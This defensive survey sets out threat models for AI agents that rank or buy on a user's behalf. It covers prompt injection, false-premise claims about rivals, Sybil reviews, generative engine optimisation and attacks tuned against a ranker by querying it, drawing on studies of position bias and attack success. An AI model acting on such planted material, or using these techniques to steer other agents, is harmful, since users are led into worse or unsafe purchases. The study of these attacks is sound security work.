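# Threat models for AI agents that choose among options on a user's behalf

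## What a choosing agent reads and who wrote it

A choosing agent is an AI system that ranks, recommends or selects among options for a user, such as products, hotels, job candidates, service providers or software packages, and that may act on the choice. Most such agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to respond to the text it receives. For each option, the agent reads a listing, meaning the text, pictures and data fields that describe it. The party offering the option usually writes the listing, and that party gains if the agent picks its option. The security problem is that this party, or one of its rivals, may be able to influence the choice by controlling some of what the agent reads.

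The public already uses these systems. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents that filter, rank and summarise information for users of news sites, search engines and shops, and points to products from Amazon and Booking.com. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*). *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, from CBS News, says millions of Americans have AI agents buy things for them, but gives no count. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also lists travel planning and the selection of medical treatment as uses.

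### One request, from wish to booking

Suppose a user asks for a quiet hotel near the station for under 150 euros. Hotel A costs 120 euros and hotel B costs 135, and both meet the user's needs. Hotel C costs 140 euros but is not quiet. The agent has done its job if it books A or B, but not if it books C.

To identify where an agent's choice can go wrong, we need to know who wrote each thing it reads. The trust boundary separates what the user or the operator (the company that runs the agent) controls from what a stranger may have written.

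The user's wish lies inside the boundary, as do the operator's standing instructions, which define the model's role and the tools it may use. This doesn't mean the operator deserves the user's trust. *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, an article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, draws on the paper *The Coasean Singularity?* to distinguish two kinds of ownership. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform or retailer, which lends it to the shopper and has a reason to design it in the seller's favour, while a "bring-your-own" agent comes with the shopper. Anyone who wants protection from the retailer as well as from strangers has to place the retailer outside the boundary.

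The agent next writes a search query from the user's wish and runs it against an index that strangers fill. Google reports in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* that the index behind its AI Mode has more than 50 billion product listings, 2 billion of which it updates every hour. Human reviewers probably couldn't read those updates before an agent does. The open web has even fewer controls, since anyone can put up a page. CBS News reports that when Podqi, a firm that monitors for intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other tools where to buy particular brands, more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. This shows that bad sites get through search, but the figure is weak evidence of how common outright fakes are, because it combines three kinds of bad site and comes from a company whose business is finding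 them.

Search returns a candidate set, the options that the agent will consider for this request. Here the set is A, B and C. The agent cannot choose a hotel that search leaves out, however quiet it is. The platform's ranking code assembles the set, typically from ratings, reviews and other signals that sellers and customers produce, so strangers can influence it even when the platform is honest.

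The agent's software then copies the listings into the model's context, which is the text the model processes at once. The context now contains both the user's sentence and hotel C's description, so the trust boundary falls inside it. A single listing may also have several authors. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* shows the record of a toothpaste as an agent receives it: a title, a price, an average rating of 4.5, a count of 44,311 reviews, and three yes-or-no fields for sponsorship, platform endorsement and low stock. On a real marketplace, the seller writes the title and sets the price, customers or people posing as customers produce the rating, and the platform awards the endorsement. The model receives all these fields as one block of text, with nothing to prove who wrote each one.

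The model then compares the options, and may write out its reasons or draw up a table. Google's AI Mode puts insights from customer reviews into such tables. A stranger's claim remains untrusted after the agent summarises it, so the agent's own comparison can contain content from outside the trust boundary. If the table has a tick for "quiet" beside hotel C, the tick came from C's listing or reviews.

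The choice is a very short output, a name or an item number, and the action follows. Google's announcement *Shop with AI Mode* describes a checkout in which the user sets the options and a spending limit, then confirms the purchase details, and the agent adds the item to a cart on the merchant's site and pays. The confirmation briefly puts the user back in control, but it is a weak check on a bad choice. The user sees hotel C at 140 euros, which is under 150, and would have to redo much of the research to find out that C is loud.

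### Why choosing differs from carrying out an order

Unlike the hotel request, "send this email to my sister" specifies the action, the recipient and the content. If the agent sends the message to somebody else, a simple program can catch the mismatch because the instruction already contained the right answer. The operator can also adopt a strict rule that text from strangers must never affect what the agent does, and the agent can still complete the email task in full.

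In the hotel task, the user says what a good answer looks like and asks the agent to find the hotel that fits. The agent has to base its answer on text that strangers supplied. If it let no outside text influence its choice, it could not choose, or would have to rely on whatever it remembered about the three hotels from training.

So the defender has to separate proper from improper influence across the boundary, which is much harder than blocking all of it. If hotel A truthfully states that its rooms face a courtyard, the agent should take that into account. It should not be swayed by the same statement from hotel C, where it is false, though the wording may be identical. The action doesn't reveal improper influence either, since booking C uses the same tool, the same kind of payment and nearly the same sum as booking B.

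The three requirements also differ in how far an agent can check them. The hotel must honour the price at checkout, and the agent can check the distance to the station on a map. But it learns whether the hotel is quiet almost entirely from descriptions and reviews, so that requirement is the natural point of attack.

### Four terms

A *threat model* is a description of what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers want and can do, and what counts as a successful attack. The attacker might be hotel C, a competitor of hotel A, or someone either of them pays. Without a threat model, the claim that an agent is "secure" has no definite meaning, because an agent that withstands hidden instructions may still accept every forged rating.

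In a *prompt injection*, somebody places text in material the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For the hotel request, this could be a passage in C's description instructing the AI to recommend C. A false statement that C is quiet contains no instruction. It is a *premise attack*, a false factual claim that changes which option the agent picks.

In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many separate accounts to sway a score or a vote. The owner of hotel C might write fifty reviews under fifty names. Each review could pass as an ordinary opinion on its own, because the deception is in how many people seem to agree.

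*Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems are more likely to cite or recommend it. *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, a guide from the University of Illinois, uses the term more narrowly, to mean getting a product included in an AI answer at all. It contrasts this with older search engine optimisation, which raises a page's position in a list of links. Much GEO is honest marketing, but the techniques do not depend on the content being true.

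### How agents choose when nobody attacks

Choosing agents have biases, and an experimenter who does not know them will mistake their effects for those of an attack. If an agent books hotel C in a fifth of trials without any attack, because C is listed first, that fifth should not be attributed to the attack.

The most detailed measurements come from ACES, a simulator by Allouah and colleagues that pairs a shopping agent with a mock online store. The store shows eight products in two rows of four, using Amazon listings from eight categories that range from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a general request to pick a good product for a typical person. For each category, the researchers generated 500 scenarios, shuffling the positions, altering prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigning "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags. Because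 the assignment was random, the tags and positions explain the change in the agent's choices, rather than hidden differences in quality. The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, which gives each listing a score and turns the scores into probabilities.

The table shows the percentage chance that an agent will choose a listing after one change, if it would otherwise choose that listing 10% of the time. The first row is calculated from coefficients published by Allouah and colleagues, who report the other rows directly.

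| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4 | 24.0 | 13.5 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Average rating up by 0.1 | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

These small changes have large effects. With the "Overall Pick" badge, a seller could charge 65% more and still be as likely to be chosen by GPT-4.1, or 138% more with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If we assume Claude Sonnet 4 weighs badges and prices for hotels as it did for toothpaste, a badge on hotel B would count more than five times as much as B's extra 15 euros.

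The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost always followed the instruction when the user named a budget, a colour or a brand. They did worse when one listing was plainly better but nobody had told them what to look for. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the better one in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. The models made fewer mistakes when the gap was larger.

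Different models also have different preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time, and some stapler brands never sold. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the leftmost column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row. Each such measurement therefore applies to one version of one model, and the three in the table date from 2025. Besbes and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview on their poster and report the same directions of effect, without sizes: position effects differ by model, sponsorship lowers a product's chance of being chosen, platform endorsement raises it considerably, and the models favor cheap, well-rated products with many reviews.

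It is unclear how far the position effect carries over to agents in use. The ACES store has no product pages, so the agent cannot look further into any product. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, let five LLMs search as well as choose, over 7,000 sessions, and compared them with field data on people. The agents searched more widely than people do, and a low rank reduced their attention to a listing less. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. Wadi and Ma conclude that displayed attributes may matter more than placement. This has mixed implications for security, because the platform controls placement, whereas sellers and reviewers supply most of the displayed attributes.

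*Fragile Preferences* (2025), a study of LLMs that compare résumés, reports that models favoured the first candidate when all were strong and later ones when the candidates were weaker. With three résumés side by side, the models favoured the middle one, and they also favoured certain names. Page design may also influence an agent's choice. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested leading LLMs on a decision task designed for people, with variations that included defaults, suggestions and highlighted information.

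Sellers can exploit such habits without lying. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three quarters of the cases, the rewrite had no measurable effect. In the rest the gains were big, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover, and the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points depending on the buying model. Telling the buying agent to ignore position barely reduced its position bias. The biases remained when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of data, so they do not come from how the models read images.

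An agent's choice can depend on preferences for certain source names that the model learned in training, as well as on the listing. Khan and colleagues tested twelve LLMs from six providers by showing them the same content under different source names and asking which was better, so any consistent preference had to come from the name. Across 70 e-commerce platforms from eight regions, the preferences were weaker than for news outlets and depended on the goods. Models chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries, which seems roughly reasonable. Other preferences made less sense, such as treating a source "established in" a given year differently from one described by its age in years.

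The twelve models were mostly small, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but the larger ones among them had stronger preferences. A model's answer when asked which source it favoured was a poor guide to its choice in a task. In tests with real Amazon sellers, simple prompting could shift a model's preferences among them, but attempts to make models disregard their source preferences mostly failed. An agent may therefore favour a well-known hotel chain over an unknown one before it reads anything about noise.

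## When a choice counts as manipulated

Suppose an agent choosing among hotels A, B and C books C, whose listing falsely calls its rooms quiet. The agent might have booked C even without the false claim, because C came first in the list or because the model misread a price. To find out whether the claim manipulated the choice, somebody has to run the request again without it and keep the hotels, their order, the user's wording and the model version the same. If the agent now books A, the false claim changed its choice.

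A choice is manipulated, roughly, if the agent picks one option with the attacker's material present and would have picked another without it, all else fixed. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) base their experiments in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* on this comparison. They record where an agent ranks an item in an unaltered list, then change the item's description and record the rank again, keeping the competitors and the item's position the same. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) study agents that choose between two software packages. Their comparison run leaves out only one false sentence about the rival package. Two models never picked the attacker's package in 180 runs without that sentence. When it was included, one model picked the package in all 90 of its runs and the other in 66 of 90.

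The phrase "all else fixed" doesn't specify what should replace the attacker's material. If the experimenter deletes C's claim to be quiet, the agent knows nothing about noise at C and may book it anyway. If the experimenter replaces the claim with the truth, that the rooms face a main road, the agent will probably book elsewhere. Deleting the claim measures the lie's effect compared with having no information about noise, which can understate the harm to a user who would have wanted the truth.

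Fixing the candidate set also has a drawback, because the measured success rate then applies only once the attacker's page has reached the agent. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put up dummy product pages that ranked too low for ordinary searches to find, so they asked the search engine to look on their own domain. An attacker would also have to get the page to the agent, which has its own probability of success.

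### What looks like manipulation and isn't

An honest mistake produces the same choice with or without the attacker's text. In the package experiments, a model called command-r7b picked the attacker's package in 45 trials, but 22 of those choices were mistakes. When Louck and colleagues deleted the whole description, the model still picked that package in those 22 trials because it kept reading the earlier of two publication dates as the more recent one.

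Position bias can also look like an attack. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents for bias when no business was attacking them. In one test, agents chose among three identical businesses, and only the order of the search results varied. The strongest models chose almost evenly, while Qwen3-4B, a small open model, took the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time. Every model had a far stronger bias toward the first offer to arrive, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases.

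Such biases can outweigh the effect of a description's wording. When Davidson and colleagues added a harmless disclaimer to a food supplement's description, the supplement reached the top two of seven in 39% of trials when it was listed first and in 15% when it was listed last.

A fair change of mind is harder to separate from manipulation, because the comparison shows only that some material caused the choice, not whether the cause was improper. Suppose Hotel A adds a true sentence saying that its rooms face a courtyard, and the agent switches from B to A. If the sentence is removed, the agent goes back to B. The comparison alone would count this as manipulation, which is absurd. People disagree about how to decide whether a cause is improper.

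### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent picks the attacker's target. It means little unless we also know how often the agent picks that target without an attack. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot to choose between invented cameras and real ones from established brands. It recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of trials without an attack and 59.4% with one, an increase of 25.4 percentage points. If the attack never stopped Copilot from recommending an invented camera it would otherwise have recommended, it caused about 43% of the invented-camera recommendations made under attack. These rates don't show which ones, so we can only say that each had about a 43% chance of being caused by the attack.

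The baseline also determines which trials to count. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave a shopping agent one false claim about stock or product lineage, and it switched from the cheaper item to the more expensive one in 73.3% of trials. For *Standing, Not Truth*, they reran the 90 scenarios on a different model. In 15 of them, the agent chose the more expensive item without any attack, so the false claim could not cause a switch. They excluded those 15 and found that the agent switched in 39 of the other 75, or 52%. Counting the 15 as successful attacks would have raised the rate to 60%.

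Whether a choice counts as manipulated also depends on which output the experimenter scores. In 72 package decisions, Louck and colleagues compared what a model chose in a written answer with what it chose when it had to call an installation tool. The two choices differed in 26.4% of cases, in both directions. For an agent that spends money, the experimenter should score the tool call rather than the written answer.

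Many agents return a ranking instead of a single pick, and users mostly look at the first few places. Davidson and colleagues therefore use the top-k rate, which is how often an option lands among the first *k* places, and split it into two parts. The entry rate is the share of options ranked outside the top *k* without the attacker's material that move in when it is present. The exit rate is the share of options ranked inside that drop out. If *b* is the top-k rate without the attack, then:

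top-k rate under attack = *b* × (1 − exit rate) + (1 − *b*) × entry rate

Suppose a hotel chain tries a new text on many of its listings, 30% of which ranked in the top two before the change. With the new text, 40% of the lower-ranked listings move into the top two (the entry rate) and 50% of the listings already there drop out (the exit rate). The share in the top two rises from 30% to 43% despite those losses. Trying the text therefore risks little for a badly ranked hotel but is unwise for a well ranked one.

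Davidson and colleagues note that both rates are zero when the material has no effect. This is strictly true only if the model always returns the same ranking for the same list, and most models have some randomness. A careful experimenter would run the unaltered list twice and use the difference between the two rankings as the baseline.

### What the user loses

None of these rates measures harm. For that, Bansal and colleagues supply a simple formula:

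utility = value × fit − price

Value is how much meeting the need is worth to the user, in money. Fit is 1 if the option meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose a quiet room near the station is worth 200 euros to the user.

| Hotel | Value × fit | Price | Utility | Loss compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 135 | 65 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 140 | −140 | 220 |

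Suppose hotels B and C each run an attack that diverts 40% of requests away from A. B's attack costs users 6 euros per request on average, and C's costs them 88. A defender who can stop only one should stop C's, but a ranking by success rate would not show this because the two rates are identical.

The size of the gap depends on treating fit as all or nothing, but a noisy room still has some value. If we give C a fit of 0.5, its utility is −40 and the diversion costs 120 euros, still eight times the cost of being sent to B. The formula also leaves out what hotel A loses. For other kinds of option, the price doesn't measure the damage, since a malicious software package may be free.

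The loss can also be negative. If hotel A invents an award and draws bookings away from B, each diverted user gains 15 euros, but the choice is still manipulated because a false claim caused it. Changed choices are not always worse when nobody has lied, either. Louck and colleagues looked at twelve choices that changed after they cut sentences from real package descriptions, and judged four to be worse, two better and six neither. An evaluation therefore needs to measure success rate and loss separately.

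### The argument that nobody can separate marketing from attack

There is a serious argument that a platform cannot tell improper influence from ordinary selling. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Sellers may lawfully try to persuade.
2. Persuasive text shifts agents' choices.
3. So a shift in choices does not show that the text was an attack.
4. What distinguishes an attack from marketing is that the attack is false.
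5. Telling true claims from false ones takes facts that the platform lacks.
6. So the platform cannot separate attack from marketing.

Nestaas and colleagues come close to this position. They note that traditional search optimisation treats matching a page to likely searches as good practice, and that the same matching influences a language model even when the page's claims are untrue. In one test, an attacker's camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time when the planted text echoed the user's wording, and at most 9% of the time otherwise. They add that flagging such manipulation might require judging whether the text is true, but leave open where the boundary should lie.

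Step 1 is defensible if it means only that some persuasion is lawful, which is enough for the argument. Step 2 is supported by good evidence, including Allouah and colleagues' tests of honest rewrites, but it is not true of all persuasive text. Nestaas and colleagues found that plain praise in the description of a plugin, an add-on tool that an assistant can call, did not sway the model, while wildly exaggerated claims did.

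Step 5 is true only of some facts. No platform knows how loud hotel C is at night, and no package registry knows whether a rival package's maintainers plan to keep maintaining it. But the platform knows the price it will charge, and it can look up an award if the awarding body publishes a list. The argument therefore works best for requirements that neither the platform nor the agent can check.

Step 4 is the weak point because it assumes that only truth could separate marketing from attack, and nothing earlier in the argument supports that. If a platform can observe some other difference, the conclusion fails even if every remaining step is correct. The conclusion is also only about detection. Manipulation that a platform can't detect is still manipulation, and a rule can still prohibit it, just as forging banknotes is prohibited even when no shopkeeper can spot the forgery.

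### Four places to draw the line

That difference might be that the material contains an instruction, that it is false, that it bypasses evaluation, or that the speaker is not entitled to say it. Hidden commands and lies about rivals are too easy to test these four possibilities well, so the five cases below are harder.

A hotel could try to influence an agent's choice in several ways. It could truthfully say that it is free of a contaminant that does not exist. It could claim an award that nobody gave it, as some restaurants did in the simulations by Bansal and colleagues. It could pay the platform to list it first, or offer real guests a discount for writing a review, whatever the review says. It could also repeatedly rewrite its accurate description until one particular model picks it as often as possible.

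| Case | Contains an instruction? | False? | Bypasses evaluation? | Speaker not entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant disclaimer | No | No, but it may mislead | Arguable | No |
| Invented award | No | Yes | No | Only under a stricter rule |
| Paid placement | No | No | Yes, if position moves the choice | No |
| Discounted genuine review | No | No | No | No, if guests may review |
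| Copy tuned to a model | No | No | In part | No |

**It contains an instruction.** This test misses all five cases, as well as the false claim about stock that moved 73.3% of purchases, which contained no instruction. It can also catch too much, because ordinary advertisements often include instructions such as "book now." Limiting the test to instructions meant for the AI seems to fix this, since an honest hotel has no need for them. Finding such an instruction is then good evidence of an attack, but not finding one is only weak evidence that there was no attack. Nestaas and colleagues found that greeting the search engine by name and praising the product was sometimes enough.

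One possible test is whether the statement that influenced the choice is false. The invented award fails this test, as it should. The common objection that platforms cannot check most claims is about enforcement, and Davidson and colleagues observe that advertising rules commonly define an offence that nobody can police perfectly. The disclaimer is more troubling because it is true but invites the reader to infer that other hotels do have the contaminant. We could widen the test to cover misleading statements, but somebody would then have to establish what the reader infers. This is difficult with people but fairly easy with an agent, because an experimenter can run it with and without the sentence. Davidson and colleagues did so and found that such a disclaimer had little effect on its own. It became dangerous when planted web pages, which contained the actual lie, described the invented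 contaminant as harmful.

**It bypasses evaluation.** Davidson and colleagues distinguish content that makes claims a reader can assess and reject from content that exploits how the reader processes information. For people, their examples of the second kind are priming, scarcity and the strategic use of colour. Of the four ways to draw the line, this is the most attractive in principle and the hardest to apply. Their own attack is difficult to classify because the agent meets an unknown term, looks it up, and avoids what seems to be a danger, which is how evaluation should work. They concede that the boundary is not always clear and that text tuned to how an agent weighs legitimate evidence is hard to classify.

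A sceptic can go further and deny that a language model has an evaluating part for anything to bypass. Asking the model does not settle the matter, since the reasons models gave in these experiments disagreed with the actual change in rank about 30% of the time. A behavioural test avoids relying on the model's account of itself by changing the wording or position of an option, keeping the information the same, and checking whether the choice changes. If a hotel wins bookings by paying for first place, although the agent has learned nothing new about it, then something other than evaluation caused the choice. Tuned copy fails this test only in part, since some of its advantage may come from stating the relevant facts more clearly, which nobody should want to forbid.

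**The speaker is not entitled to make the claim.** Louck and colleagues propose this criterion as a direct answer to the problem that Nestaas and colleagues left open. A hotel may describe its own rooms, but it has no standing to announce that a competitor has closed. The platform already knows who published each listing, so it can apply the rule without checking whether the competitor has closed. This observable difference is missing from step 4.

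The rule covers one part of the problem well and the rest hardly at all. As Louck and colleagues state it, the rule lets a publisher say anything about itself, so C's invented award and its false claim to be quiet both pass. A platform could allow only the body that grants an award to announce it, but no equivalent body exists for quietness. The rule can also block true warnings, because it forbids a developer from saying that somebody else's package contains a vulnerability. Louck and colleagues reply that the platform can authorise recognised security teams to issue such warnings, and they accept that a platform that skips this step will suppress legitimate ones.

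The review written for a discount crosses none of the four lines, because the guest was real, the opinion is honest and guests are entitled to review. Any fault lies in the sample, since the discount changes who writes a review. That could matter a good deal to an agent as sensitive to small differences in rating as those that Allouah and colleagues tested. The discount is relevant but the agent cannot see it, so the remedy is to disclose it.

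No single line between proper and improper material completes the definition, so a threat model has to state which kinds of material it treats as improper. It can sensibly use different lines for different purposes. If a passage contains an instruction aimed at the agent, the agent can justifiably ignore the whole passage. The agent should check who is making a claim about a competitor, and it should check a claimed award against the awarding body's list. When paid position or mere phrasing changes the choice, treating the result as a defect in the agent is more useful than treating it as an offence by the seller, because a rule against good copywriting would be unenforceable and the next seller could still exploit the bias.

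## Attackers, their goals and their capabilities

A threat model must also specify who would supply the improper material, and "a dishonest seller" is too vague. The owner of hotel C can rewrite C's description but cannot control what guests write about hotel A. A defence that checks who published each listing may stop the owner but do nothing about a stranger who cannot edit C's listing but can post reviews of A from fifty accounts.

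### Goals

Most published attacks aim to promote the attacker's own option. Attacks that aim to demote a rival need a different measurement. Suppose an agent normally books hotel A for 60% of requests, B for 30% and C for 10%. Somebody posts a false report of bedbugs at A, and the shares become 10%, 70% and 20%. A has lost 50 percentage points, of which B gained 40 and C gained 10. An evaluator who counts only bookings of C will call this a weak attack, even if the attacker's aim was to hurt A.

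An attacker can divert the payment without changing the agent's choice. For example, the agent may correctly pick hotel A but then pay on a copy of A's site or into an account that doesn't belong to A. Any measure based only on the chosen option would count this as a success, so the evaluator also has to check who received the money.

Other attackers want to harm the user. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, list fraudulent services, unsafe operators and malicious software packages as options an attacker might promote, though they test only the commercial goal. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, warn of a tool that imitates a legitimate one and gains access to private data. One success in a thousand requests may be enough for such an attacker. A defence that cuts the success rate from 60% to 5% may therefore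 be good enough against a hotel seeking more bookings but far too weak against an attacker who wants to harm the user.

An attacker may also want to discredit the marketplace. A competing booking site gains whenever the agent makes a visibly bad choice, whichever hotel it picks, so the right measure of the attack's success is the average loss over all requests. The attacker in *Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has nearly the opposite aim. It is a merchant who wants one product recommended more often without making the other recommendations worse.

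### Positions

A seller controls one listing, as does an applicant when the options are job candidates. The agent will almost certainly read that listing once search has returned it. A reviewer can post under any listing, including a rival's, but each review is only one of many. The owner of an outside web page needs no account with the booking site and controls everything on the page, including the date and the supposed author, but it is difficult to get search to return the page.

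An attacker with many accounts can influence numbers as well as text, because platforms turn clicks, purchases and ratings into signals. A seller's agent that talks to the buyer's agent can read the buyer's question before answering and choose when to answer. Answering first might be enough to win the sale, since every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive.

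One person can hold several positions. Hao and colleagues' merchant edits a listing and also runs accounts, and the owner of hotel C could ask a cousin to write reviews. A threat model that confines the attacker to one position should include the reason they can't take another. Suppose the booking site accepts reviews only from guests who have paid for a stay. This rule protects hotels from false complaints much better than it protects users from false praise. Fifty fake complaints about hotel A would cost the attacker 6,000 euros, all paid to A, while fifty fake compliments for C would cost its owner only the site's commission, because the owner gets the rest back.

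### The capability tuple

Louck and colleagues specify their attacker with a capability tuple, a fixed list of five entries. *Read* covers what the attacker can see, and *write* covers what they can change. *Invoke and schedule* covers whether they can start the agent's actions or control when those actions happen. *Trust* covers which identity and integrity checks they pass. The fifth entry lists what the attacker can't control, which makes assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them.

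The attacker is the lawful publisher of a software package. It reads the public catalogue, writes free text in its own entry and contacts nobody. Its account is genuine, and its entry passes every integrity check the platform performs. It does not control the rival's entry, the timing, the retrieval order, the model, the prompt, the user or the structured fields of any entry, including its own.

The assumption about structured fields suits a registry that records publication dates and download counts itself. It suits a travel site badly, because a hotel normally sets its own price and ticks its own amenities. Anyone who copied the tuple unchanged would leave out a false tick beside "soundproofed rooms". For the hotel request, the entries might look like this:

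| Attacker | Read | Write | Invoke and schedule | Trust | Outside its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of hotel C | All public listings and reviews | C's description, pictures, amenities and price | Times its own edits | Verified business account | Other listings, ranking, model |
| Reviewer | The same | Reviews of A, B and C | Times its own posts | Ordinary guest account | All listings, platform badges |
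| Owner of a web page | The public web | Everything on that page | Changes the page at will | No check to pass | Whether search returns the page |
| Holder of many accounts | Public pages and what the site shows each account | Ratings, bookings, reviews | Times bursts of activity | Each account looks ordinary | The formula behind the score |
| C's sales agent | The buyer's messages | Its replies | Can answer first | The site knows it acts for C | Rival offers, the user's wish |

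The trust column shows which defences are pointless. Checking that hotel C is a real business does nothing against its real owner.

Louck and colleagues add that their attack works only if the claim reaches the context the agent reasons over and bears on the criterion the agent uses to decide. A false report that A's pool has closed would probably not matter to a user who asked for quiet. If a relevant false review reaches the context for 30% of requests and changes the choice in 60% of those, it changes 18% of choices overall.

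### Knowing the model and knowing the rivals

Researchers usually classify attackers by what they know about the model. An attacker with full knowledge (white-box access) has the model's weights and can calculate which wording changes should raise the target's rank. An attacker with query-only (black-box) access can submit lists and see the resulting rankings. An attacker with neither must write the text without feedback.

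More access to the ranker did not always give a stronger attack in *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 methods on 729 target items and scored them all with one ranking prompt. Its main ranker was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Three methods that used the model's weights raised the target by the equivalent of at most 0.3 places in a list of ten. The six best rewriting styles, which required no contact with the ranker, raised it by 0.7 to 1.1 places. A search that repeatedly queried the deployed system raised it the most.

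The comparison is not quite even, because the white-box attackers had the weights but not the platform's prompt, whereas the querying attacker could see how each attempt scored under the real prompt. The result shows that feedback from the live system is more useful to an attacker than the weights alone, and an attacker with both might do better still. The ranking also depends partly on how the results are averaged. When Nimase and colleagues gave every target equal weight, one white-box method overtook the weakest of those six rewriting styles.

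The claims an attacker can make depend on what the attacker knows about rival listings. To claim that hotel A has lost its fire certificate, the attacker must know that A competes for the same requests, and must have read A's data to avoid contradicting it. Louck and colleagues chose false statements that the rival's structured fields did not directly contradict. They point out that Shi and colleagues' attacker cannot make this kind of claim because it cannot read the competing entries. Access to the model's weights would not provide the missing facts about the rival.

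Attackers differ in how much they know about the model and about the competing options. A job applicant might have a copy of the employer's screening model but cannot read the other résumés. They can polish their own résumé and cast doubt on the other applicants as a group, but they cannot accuse a named competitor of faking a degree. Davidson and colleagues tested disclaimers that cast this kind of general doubt by hinting that other products contained a contaminant. A hotel may know nothing about the model, but it can read every listing on the site, so it can write a false warning about a specific competitor.

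A black-box attack may still require a great deal of knowledge about rivals. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE as a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the model. But the query-based version starts with the exact query and every candidate's text. It drafts an argument for the desired ranking, appends the draft to the target's listing, asks the model for a ranking, and revises the draft until the result is close enough to the desired one. In practice, a hotel could collect its rivals' listings, but it would not know how the next user will phrase the request or which rivals the search will return.

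### Five published threat models

The table lists the assumptions of five published threat models. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for persuasive listings, mainly on attacks taken from CORE. Shi and colleagues call their attack ToolHijacker. Hao and colleagues study a newer kind of recommender, which keeps a written memory for each user, and in some designs for each product, that a language model revises after each interaction.

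| Attacker | Reads | Writes | Queries and actions | Cannot see or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful publisher (Louck and colleagues) | The public catalogue | Free text in its own entry | None | Rival entries, structured fields, retrieval order, model |
| Seller (Yu and colleagues) | The query and all candidates, through CORE | Its own listing | Queries a ranker repeatedly | Other listings, the defence |
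| Reviewer (Zendel and colleagues) | Public pages; knows the service category | Reviews on public platforms | None | Model, prompt, retriever, detectors |
| Merchant with a few controlled users (Hao and colleagues) | Public profiles and reviews, recommendations to its own accounts | Its own description | Its accounts click, buy and rate | Reviews, memories, model |
| ToolHijacker (Shi and colleagues) | Platform guidelines, but no rival entries | One tool's name and description | No queries; practises on its own copies | Rival entries, retriever, model, length of the shortlist |

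Assuming that an attacker can do little makes a successful attack more convincing but a successful defence less so, because the defence may fail against a more capable attacker.

Louck and colleagues' publisher is the most modest of the five attackers and is realistic wherever sellers write their own descriptions. However, their experiments give the agent both packages, so the publisher's claim always reaches the agent's context. The publisher also acts under a verified name, so the platform knows whom to suspend. The threat of suspension may deter a hotel with a reputation to lose, but it will do little to deter someone who can quickly open a new account.

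Zendel and colleagues' main test assumes that the attacker wrote a quarter of the reviews on the page and that the model already has the page. A hotel with 30 genuine reviews would need 10 fake ones to reach a quarter, but a hotel with 3,000 would need 1,000. The attacker could manage with fewer if the agent reads only the latest reviews. Assuming that the model already has the page makes the attack look more effective than it would be when a retriever chooses among many pages, a case Zendel and colleagues test separately. The assumption is accurate for an AI browser that reads whatever page the user has open. The test may also understate the threat, because nobody tuned the planted reviews to get past the detectors, which an adaptive attacker would try to do.

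Yu and colleagues' test favours the attacker by letting it optimise its text against the same version of GPT-4o mini and the same ten candidates used in the test, which few sellers could do. The test also favours the defence by assuming that the attacker does not know how it works. That would be hard to maintain, because Yu and colleagues want the platform to tell sellers why it flagged a listing so that they can appeal, and sellers would learn something about the detector from these notices.

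Hao and colleagues do not let their merchant post reviews, though they accept that a merchant could. This is a sensible way to isolate the effects of the description and the system's memory, but it understates what a real merchant who already runs fake accounts could do. On the other hand, the attack depends on a recommender design that they call emerging, so it is weak evidence about shops whose recommenders have no such memory.

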